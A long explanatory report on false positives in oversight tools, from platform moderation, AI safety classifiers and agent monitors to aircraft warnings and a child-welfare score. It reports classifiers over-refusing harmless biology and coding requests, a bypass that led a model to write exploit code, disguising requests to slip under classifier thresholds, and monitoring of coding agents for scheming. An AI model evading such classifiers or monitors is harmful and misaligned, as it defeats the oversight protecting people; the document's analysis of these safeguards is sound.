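In March 2020 the company sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let its software remove many videos without human review. It knew that some of those videos would be harmless. Removing only as many videos as the remaining staff could check would have kept mistakes low but left more harmful videos online. The company accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

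The removal totals below come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal numbers come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

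Software first detected 95 per cent of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

The reinstated videos were only 1.4 per cent of all removals that quarter, but this is a minimum error rate, because users appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals. Half of the appealed removals were wrong. If the same were true of all removals, there would have been 5.7 million mistakes. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeals show that the software was making more mistakes than before, but the total number remains very uncertain.

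YouTube also stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. A strike is a formal penalty that can eventually lead to a creator losing their channel. The company assigned extra staff to appeals as well. Creators could still have harmless videos removed, but they were less likely to lose their channels as a result.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human moderators. He acknowledged that machines were less precise, Tubefilter reported. YouTube restored some human review but kept automated detection, and people still review appeals today.

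### Meta stops looking for lesser violations

Meta's filters for Facebook and Instagram used to scan for every kind of rule violation. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would act only after someone reported a post. It would also require much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

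Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that he was more worried about these changes than about the end of fact-checking, which had attracted most of the attention. Meta would now rely on reports for several categories of content, including bullying, harassment and self-harm. This shifted some of the work from software to users, and a bullied teenager may be afraid to report a classmate. Meta later said it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

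The digital rights group EFF considered Meta's plans to reduce automated flagging and add staff for appeals good steps in theory. But it opposed the new hate speech rules that Meta announced at the same time.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), staff audited the automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while working to improve them. They also raised thresholds, gave some classifiers more signals and required several layers of review before some removals.

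### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 per cent on a weekly basis.

A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as much content, without becoming any more accurate. If 150 of its 1,000 removals are wrong, its precision is 85 per cent. If it then makes 500 removals and 75 are wrong, its precision is the same. Meta's total removals in some categories fell by as much as half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Social Media Today made the same objection and pointed to a steep drop in action against bullying.

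Meta began publishing its precision later that year, which helps to separate the two effects. In the third quarter of 2025, worldwide precision was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it was about 91 per cent on Facebook and about 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta calculates these figures by having people check a sample of its enforcement actions, and it acknowledges that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes too.

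The earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Precision has therefore probably improved, but by less than the fall in US mistakes might suggest. If the share of wrong removals fell from 15 to 10 per cent and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by only a third. For mistakes to fall by 75 per cent, Meta would also have had to cut its removals by more than 60 per cent. This comparison is rough because it combines US and worldwide figures.

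Even at 90 per cent precision, many people lose legitimate posts. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean at least 10 million wrongful removals. The number of mistakes can also rise suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

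### Harmful content after the change

Unlike many operators of oversight tools, Meta also estimates how much it misses. It samples what people see on its platforms and calculates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, with Meta's explanation for each change.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
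|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06 to 0.07 per cent | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09 per cent | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19 to 0.20 per cent | Mostly new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15 to 0.16 per cent | Meta adjusted its automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20 to 0.21 per cent | Real-world events |

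Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, but not all of that increase can be attributed to the looser filters. In 2025 Meta changed how people labelled the samples, and in March 2026 it said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so the later figures are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. Wars and attacks can also lead people to share more violent footage.

The looser filters explain part of the rise. Meta attributed an increase in violent content in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which included raising some thresholds, and said it had since taken steps to limit the effect. A university that has cancelled a detector cannot correct course so easily.

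The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase, about one more view in every 10,000, to a spike in March. But an average over all views cannot show whether a few people are seeing far more abuse than before, which was closer to Béjar's concern.

The digital rights organisation SMEX (2025) raised a more basic problem. Meta had changed its rules on hate speech as well as its enforcement. A post that broke the old rules but is acceptable under the new ones no longer counts as a violation or a miss. Measured prevalence could then stay the same even if people were seeing more of what Meta used to call hate speech.

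### Why Claude Fable 5 refused to explain protein

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an AI model that it considered capable enough to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Safety classifiers checked users' requests and the model's output. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the company sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

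Anthropic chose to block almost all biology questions at first. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist who asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch got a fallback. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic's users had complained about false flags before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) describes more than 30 reports in April about an earlier model's classifier, some involving ordinary software development. With Fable 5, Anthropic knew in advance that it would block many harmless requests.

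The company calls the extra blocking a safety margin, meant to make the filter harder to trick. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and dangerous requests normally score above 0.8. An attacker might disguise a request that would have scored 0.9 so that it scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would miss the disguised request, but a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, such as a student's question about how viruses enter cells.

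Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while staff refined the classifiers. Unlike a university, which can teach without an AI detector, Anthropic did not want to offer Fable 5 to the public without its filters, so it had a strong reason to repair them instead of dropping them.

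### A stricter cyber filter

Anthropic's next major change to the filters made one of them stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

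Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the request fell within the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

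User complaints about false flags put pressure on a company to loosen its filters, while a published bypass can push it to tighten them. A government that can take a product off the market has far more influence than a user who complains. The cyber filter therefore became stricter within three weeks of the launch, while biology users waited about two months for a looser one.

### The retrained biology classifier

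On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules for what it should block and allow, and listed harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it.

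Users could now expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design could still trigger one, because the same work can be used for medicine or weapons. Flagged biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one Anthropic had used at launch.

The reduction also suggests that the first version was imprecise. About 85 per cent of its fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. Its precision at launch was therefore probably below 15 per cent, unless the new version misses many requests that the old one rightly blocked.

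That exception matters because a drop in fallbacks does not show how many dangerous requests now reach the stronger model. In the invented example below, users send 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| | At launch | After retraining, if the classifier is better | After retraining, if it is merely more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 90,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 99 | 98 | 60 |
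| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.11 per cent | 0.73 per cent | 0.44 per cent |

Fallbacks drop by 85 per cent in both versions of the update, and users would notice the same improvement. Precision also rises in both, so publishing it would not distinguish them; only the number of missed requests would.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger for harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a false negative rate. The retraining it described gives some reason to believe the classifier improved, since a company that only wanted fewer fallbacks could have raised the threshold without rewriting the rules. But Anthropic also said it moved the boundary so that the classifier blocks fewer requests within the safety margin. A smaller margin leaves less protection against disguised requests unless the classifier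 has become harder to fool.

The remaining false flags can also cost users money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, but not for cyber requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, though it did not give the rates. It still tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work.

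### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard because Anthropic worried that rival developers would use the model to build powerful AI without adequate protections. When a classifier detected a request about advanced AI development, such as designing the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic secretly made the answer less useful.

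According to the original description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version of the model. It expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Critics protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Other critics feared that academics could no longer test the model reliably. Someone comparing Fable 5 with another model might publish a low score without knowing that Anthropic had weakened the answers.

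Anthropic apologised and reversed the decision the day after the launch. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic kept the restriction and changed only what a flag triggered and whether users were told. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought the company should drop the restriction entirely.

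Anthropic had kept the safeguard secret partly to avoid false positives. People can test a visible filter repeatedly until they find a way around it, so it would have to cover more requests than a hidden one. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

The argument is reasonable, but it is based only on the number of false flags. With a visible false flag, the user loses some time and ends up with a weaker model. With a hidden one, the user may rely on a bad answer and have no reason to try another model or complain, so Anthropic would have lost a source of information about its mistakes. Even if the hidden version flagged fewer harmless requests, each mistake could have done more damage.

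### OpenAI's extra checks

OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests, and it has the same difficulty with innocent ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks its model to find vulnerabilities in code, and who may want to repair the code or attack it. The company warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them.

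With GPT-5.6, released later in 2026, OpenAI added a slower form of review. When a request looks risky in Codex, its coding tool, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional checks. The user can wait, and the answer continues if the request passes. They can also choose to send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. Anthropic switches models automatically by default, but users can turn this off and decide each time.

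A false flag does less harm when it delays a response than when it causes a refusal. But OpenAI's flags can also affect a user's later requests. After many suspicious requests, the company may temporarily check everything an account sends to the affected models, including questions unrelated to security or biology. Reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button doesn't lift these checks.

Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model for developers who build their own products on it when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business hasn't given each of its customers a separate identifier, one customer's behaviour can affect the whole business. A business can contact support if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends.

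Account-level checks make sense against an attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps. But they also tend to flag security researchers, whose ordinary work produces many requests that look suspicious. The filter's mistakes therefore mostly affect a small group that includes some of the people best able to fix vulnerabilities.

### Exemptions for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to this problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI began testing Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now has separate approvals called Daybreak Blue and, for specialist models, Daybreak Red. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

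Exempting some users from a filter can remove many false flags without changing the threshold for everyone else. Suppose a cyber filter wrongly flags 10,000 requests a day and verified professionals send 8,000 of them. Exempting those professionals would cut false flags by 80 per cent. Raising the threshold enough to get the same reduction would also let through more requests from criminals.

The companies then depend on their identity checks, but someone could steal a verified account, or a trusted employee could misuse one. OpenAI therefore still prohibits verified users from some activities, such as creating malware and testing systems without permission. It also limits each approval to a particular person or service, organisation, model and product.

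A verification programme also excludes people who have a legitimate need but no recognised employer, such as a student learning to test software or an amateur who looks for vulnerabilities. They would keep getting false flags. If the most influential users, such as hospitals and security companies, no longer have a reason to complain, the operator may feel less pressure to improve the filter for everyone else.

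Exemptions can also fail for technical reasons. Some users complained in April 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 didn't recognise their approved cybersecurity exemptions when they connected through its API, SC Media reported.

### Repair or abandonment by degrees

Narrowing a filter repairs it if the filter makes fewer false flags but still catches nearly all the real cases it caught before. If each change also lets more real cases through, the company is gradually abandoning the filter, which eventually still runs but rarely stops what it was built to stop. Users may not be able to tell the difference, because they see fewer blocked messages either way.

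Meta's higher precision suggests that it repaired part of its filter, but it also abandoned part of the filter's job when it openly stopped searching for many lesser violations. That decision may be reasonable if the filter removed too much legitimate speech, but it is not a repair just because it reduced mistakes. Meta still looks for severe violations and tightened some of its detection after violent content increased, so it has not gradually given up on the whole filter.

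Outsiders would need figures from before and after a change to judge it: how many cases the filter checked, how many it flagged, what share of the flags were correct and what share of real cases it missed. The company would have to use the same rules and measurement method both times. It should also disclose how many users are exempt and when it changed its settings, since either could explain a fall in flags.

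Meta can estimate how many harmful posts it misses by having staff check a sample of the posts that stay online. Anthropic would learn much less from a random sample of AI conversations, because people planning biological attacks are extremely rare and disguise their requests. Testers could instead run the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and publish the share that each missed. Keeping the requests secret would prevent attackers from learning which ones get past the classifiers.

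Anthropic has already let researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, test the cyber safeguards before and after the June update. Anthropic reported that the researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. A similar test for biology would compare the launch classifier with its August replacement.

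## Why some tools with frequent false alarms are kept

Large platforms keep their filters partly because people could never check everything by hand. Terrain warnings in aircraft, fraud flags on payment cards, plagiarism checkers and a child-welfare score in Pennsylvania have also lasted for years, although many of their flags are wrong. These tools can be compared with abandoned ones on how often their flags are wrong, how much harm a false alarm does, how quickly someone can check a flag, who can contest it and who requires the tool. Four hand-picked tools are not enough to establish why tools last, but the comparison can rule out some explanations.

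### Ground proximity warnings in aircraft

In the early 1970s, airline crews repeatedly flew working aircraft into mountains, water and flat ground because they did not know how low they were. In 1974 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems in their large turbine-powered aircraft.

The first systems measured height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground and times its return. If the ground was getting closer too quickly, an alarm sounded to warn the crew to pull up. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the sensor looked straight down, so a crew heading for a steep slope might get only 10 to 15 seconds' warning, or less. The design also caused false alarms, because when an aircraft passed safely over a ridge, its height above the ground dropped suddenly, as if it were descending. The International Federation of Airworthiness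 recalls that the system gave false results on the approaches to some runways and that crews sometimes ignored it. In a 1979 letter to the FAA, the NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, wrote that the noise of the alarm had evidently drowned out the crew's conversation in one accident.

But the warnings were already preventing crashes. In a report for NASA, Porter and Loomis (1981) counted about 18 serious incidents in which a warning from this system, or from a similar one used by air traffic controllers, first prompted the recovery. In six of them, it was apparently the only warning.

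A redesigned system followed in 1996. According to the NBAA, a business aviation association, it combined GPS with a worldwide database of terrain and obstacles, so it could look ahead of the aircraft as well as down. But false alarms continued. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that a study by the UK regulator, covering the year to March 2006, found seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine ones. Only about one in eight warnings was therefore genuine, which is about the same precision as the first Epic sepsis model had.

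The regulator feared that pilots would react too slowly, but pilots had far fewer alarms to deal with than hospital nurses did. The airlines' flight data contained only 54 of these terrain warnings in the year. Responding to a false warning also costs far less than a crash. If an unnecessary climb cost £1,000 in fuel and delay and a crash cost £500 million, climbing at every warning would be worthwhile even if only one in 400,000 were genuine.

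The accident record supports keeping the system. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*, a profile of the engineer behind it, puts the rate of these crashes at 1.5 per million scheduled airline departures in the 1960s and 0.15 in 2015. Better navigation and training probably account for part of the fall. But many of the remaining crashes happened in regions where the system was not compulsory, which suggests it helped.

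Honeywell, the manufacturer, also kept improving the system. In *Indispensable Upgrades*, Bateman (2008) argued that aircraft with GPS and the latest software and maps had hardly any unwanted alerts. Bateman worked for Honeywell and so had an interest in promoting upgrades, but one update was free. According to FlightGlobal, that update reduced false alarms and extended protection, which had stopped one nautical mile before the runway, to a quarter of a mile before it. A Mexicana jet without the update hit power lines 0.6 miles from the runway, and its crew got no alert. The update reduced both false alarms and missed alerts, whereas changing the alert threshold reduces one but increases the other.

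Dependence on GPS has since created a new source of false alarms. Near conflict zones, fake satellite signals can make the system miscalculate the aircraft's position and trigger a "pull up" warning at a safe height. A working group on the problem called the number of false alerts "astounding" in findings on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that airlines were telling pilots they might have to turn off some features or ignore false commands. In July 2026, the European regulator's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) still listed false terrain warnings among the effects. Pilots have therefore limited or bypassed the system in some places, but airlines must still carry it.

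### Fraud flags on payment cards

When someone pays by card, the bank's software scores the purchase in a fraction of a second. If the score is above a threshold, the bank may decline the payment, or hold it and text the customer to ask whether the purchase is genuine.

Most payments flagged as fraud are probably legitimate. In *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2018), Roy Wedge and colleagues quote estimates that about one flag in five is correct and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. This is unsurprising when fraud is rare. If one purchase in 1,000 were fraudulent and the software caught 80 per cent of the frauds, wrongly flagging just 0.32 per cent of honest purchases would mean that only one flag in five was correct.

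A cardholder can usually correct a false fraud flag by replying to the bank's message, because they know whether they made the purchase. The check on telephone benefit claims in the US also asked people to confirm who they were, but that could mean travelling to a government office. A student accused of using AI knows the truth too, but the university can't take the student's word for it. The bank has much less reason to doubt a cardholder's answer, because an honest cardholder also wants to stop a thief.

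Asking the cardholder to confirm a payment is unreliable when a criminal has tricked them into making it. The victim may confirm the payment because they believe it is genuine, giving the bank a quick but wrong answer.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep flagging transactions. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the losses. European Union rules require payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, but American banks do it largely to protect themselves. They can compare the fraud they prevent with the business they lose. Shops also lose sales to false flags, and customers may be left without a way to pay, so a bank may tolerate more false flags than it would if it bore all the harm itself.

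### Matched text and AI scores

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector over false accusations but kept the company's plagiarism checker. The checker also flags plenty of writing that isn't plagiarized, which can include quotations, reference lists and the assignment's own instructions. It compares a paper with web pages, publications and other students' work, highlights the matching passages and reports what share of the paper they make up.

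Institutions can keep a text-matching checker despite its frequent false alarms because instructors can inspect each match. Suppose the checker finds that 30 per cent of a history essay matches other texts. The report shows that 22 per cent is properly quoted, 5 per cent is the bibliography and 3 per cent is an unattributed paragraph from a website. Most of the matches are harmless, and the instructor can find the paragraph that matters in a few minutes. The student can see the same website and argue that the paragraph is common knowledge or that a footnote went missing.

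If the AI detector gave the same essay a score of 30 per cent, the instructor could only reread the highlighted sentences, because there would be no original text to compare them with.

Privacy concerns are a weaker explanation for the university's choice. Davis warned instructors that sending student work to an outside AI detector could violate students' intellectual property rights and privacy law. The plagiarism checker also sends student work to an outside company, though under a university contract.

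Text-matching tools miss cheating when a student paraphrases thoroughly or has AI write something new, because there is no source to match. If students who once copied now use AI, these tools will miss a growing share of cheating. Instructors might not notice, because the matches they see would still be easy to check.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The continued use of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the hardest of the four cases to explain, because a false alarm can lead to a family being investigated. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool affects only other reports.

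Screeners first take the details of a report and check who lives in the household. The software then draws on county records, including those of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. It estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the children in past reports, so scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 per cent. But the county uses the highest score in the household, so a larger share of reports falls in that range. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, found that 24 per cent of reports would get the high-risk flag.

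The researchers tested the second version of the tool on past reports. A child was later removed in 47.6 per cent of the reports it flagged, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives about 43 per cent. By this measure, more than half of the flags were false. Some of these may still have been useful, because a family may have needed help even if no child was removed. A removal doesn't prove that a flag was right either, because removals depend partly on decisions by the same agency.

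The researchers therefore compared the flags with hospital records. After a high-risk flag, the odds of treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high as after other reports. They also checked for a link with cancer, which the score should not predict, and found no significant one overall. Among non-Black children, however, the odds were 1.68 times as high for cancer and 1.60 times as high for abusive injury. The score may partly reflect something other than the risk of abuse, such as how often these children go to hospital.

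### How Allegheny staff use the score

A high-risk flag makes an investigation the default, but a supervisor can override it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), staff investigated only 66 per cent of the flagged reports in the first 17 months. In a review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites an earlier study that put the override rate at about a quarter.

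A software fault during this period showed that staff were not overriding the tool at random. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. Staff investigated 57 per cent of the reports that had a high-risk flag only because of an error. They investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of other reports in that range. Staff could still see the original records and hear what the caller said, so they had some means of noticing wrong scores.

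The tool also gave staff little extra work. They already had to decide what to do about every report, and they investigated about 45 per cent of them both before and after its introduction. But the mix of reports they investigated changed. Before the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports it would have flagged as high-risk, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of those it flagged. In Illinois, by contrast, the child-welfare score overwhelmed caseworkers with alerts.

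A wrong score also has a limited effect, because the investigators who visit a family never see it. It can lead to an unnecessary investigation but should not directly influence their conclusions. By contrast, an instructor who has seen a detector's score may also be the person who rereads the essay, so the score could influence that second reading.

### Evaluations and criticism

The newest evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compares reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

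| Share of neglect reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, nothing substantiated: Black children | 24.8 per cent | 20.2 per cent |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated: White children | 21.7 per cent | 17.8 per cent |
| Not investigated, child removed within six months: Black children | 3.0 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Not investigated, child removed within six months: White children | 1.5 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

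Unsubstantiated investigations and missed cases both became less common. A general trend is unlikely to explain the fall in unsubstantiated investigations, because they rose over the same period among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect. The researchers had no such comparison for missed cases. Two of the three researchers also helped build the tool, so they have a stake in its reputation.

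They found that the gap between Black and White families in the chance of being investigated narrowed by about 31 per cent. It later widened again, except among the highest-risk reports. For those reports, the published article gives a reduction of 65 per cent. The county's 2024 review had quoted 83 per cent, from an earlier version of the research.

Critics view the tool less favourably. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits staff, not the tool, with reducing racial disparities, because they overruled some of its recommendations. This is compatible with the newer evaluation, since staff using the tool could have produced a narrower racial gap than the tool would have alone, and also a narrower one than staff did before they had it.

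Statisticians at HRDAG (2023), who examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, were concerned that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, and the US Justice Department shared this concern. Parents cannot erase old records of jail or mental health treatment, so a past problem may keep raising their score. According to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, families also cannot learn their scores, which makes the scores almost impossible to contest.

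Oregon dropped its own child-welfare score soon after that investigation came out in 2022, but Allegheny kept the tool that was investigated. Bad press alone therefore does not explain which tools institutions abandon. Allegheny had already published evaluations and could cite evidence in the tool's favour. Its officials may also have been more committed to the tool because they had pioneered it.

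The tool still appears to be in use in 2026. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense, and so does a July 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

### What the surviving tools have in common

| | Terrain warning | Card-fraud flag | Text-matching | Allegheny score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 7 in 8 (UK, 2005–06) | About 4 in 5, by one estimate | Unknown, but harmless matches are common | Just over half, judged by later removals |
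| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary climb | A declined or delayed purchase | A few minutes' reading | An investigation of a family |
| Time needed to check | Seconds or minutes | Seconds | Minutes | Up to 60 days |
| Who can contest it | The crew | The cardholder | The student | Staff, but not the family |
| Who requires it | Aviation regulators | EU rules, or the bank itself | The university | The county |

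High precision does not explain why these tools were kept. False alarms from three of them can be checked quickly, but checking one from Allegheny's tool can take two months. Quick checks also don't guarantee that a tool will be kept. Police could search a flagged subway passenger in minutes, but New York's trial of weapons scanners did not lead to a contract.

Text-matching has lasted longer than AI detection partly because people can inspect its evidence. That doesn't explain why banks keep fraud detection, since cardholders never see how a fraud score was calculated. Tools may last because someone can find out, by whatever means, whether an alarm was correct. Even so, the University of Southampton decided to give up Turnitin's plagiarism checker over how the company might use student papers.

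All four tools leave staff with a manageable workload, because alarms are rare, checks are quick or someone has to make the decision anyway. A manageable workload seems almost necessary for staff to keep using a tool, but it is not sufficient. Chicago's first list of people at risk of being killed had only 426 names, and most commanders still did little with it.

The operators of these tools also have a strong reason to fear missing a real case. A crew could die, a bank could lose money, a university could award a degree to a cheat, and a county could fail to protect a child. Illinois had the same reason as Allegheny, but it dropped its score after the score missed children who died. Fear of missing a case keeps a tool in use only while people believe the tool finds such cases.

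### Survival without merit

A tool can also stay in use for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Airlines could not legally remove the first terrain warning systems, even if their crews distrusted them, so the systems' survival in the 1970s is weak evidence of their quality. The mandate may have kept them in use long enough for engineers to fix them. But a legal basis does not always protect a tool. A court declared the law behind the Dutch SyRI system non-binding.

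Universities may keep text-matching software partly out of inertia. They have built it into their course websites, and instructors know how to use it. Removing it would take effort, so it might stay even if it caught far less cheating than it once did.

Some tools may last because staff can easily ignore them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a child-welfare score similar to Allegheny's. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. They did not object to such tools in principle. Staff have little reason to demand the removal of a score that rarely changes their decisions, but such a score also does little good. This explanation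 fits Allegheny less well, because decisions there did change.

The people a tool flags may also lack the power to stop its use. Customers may leave a bank that wrongly declines too many payments, but a family cannot choose a different child-welfare agency. Families in Allegheny do not know their scores, so the absence of successful challenges is not evidence that the flags are fair.

A randomised trial could provide better evidence of the tool's merit, but Allegheny decided against one, mainly for practical reasons, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Larimer County in Colorado ran a trial of a similar tool, in which staff saw the score for some reports and not for others. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that showing staff the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. However, only about 4 per cent of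 the children in Larimer's system were Black, while about half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, so the trial provides little evidence about the families at the centre of the dispute in Pittsburgh.

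## Monitoring AI agents: which causes of abandonment apply

AI companies use agent monitors to check the agents that write and run code for their own staff, and similar monitors for agents that customers use. These monitors are recent, so older oversight tools are the best guide to whether companies will keep them. But an AI agent can't appeal, sue or complain to a newspaper, so some of the pressures that ended other tools don't apply.

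### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI's coding agents can reach some of the company's internal systems, including the code behind its safeguards. In March 2026 the company described how it monitors them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read each session after it ends. It has access to the whole conversation, the commands the agent ran and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a task. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts staff.

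*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. The monitor picks out suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers decide whether the behaviour is concerning and how to respond. The review happens after the session, so it can't prevent the first harmful action, but it also doesn't slow the agent down.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those came from staff provoking bad behaviour to test the system.

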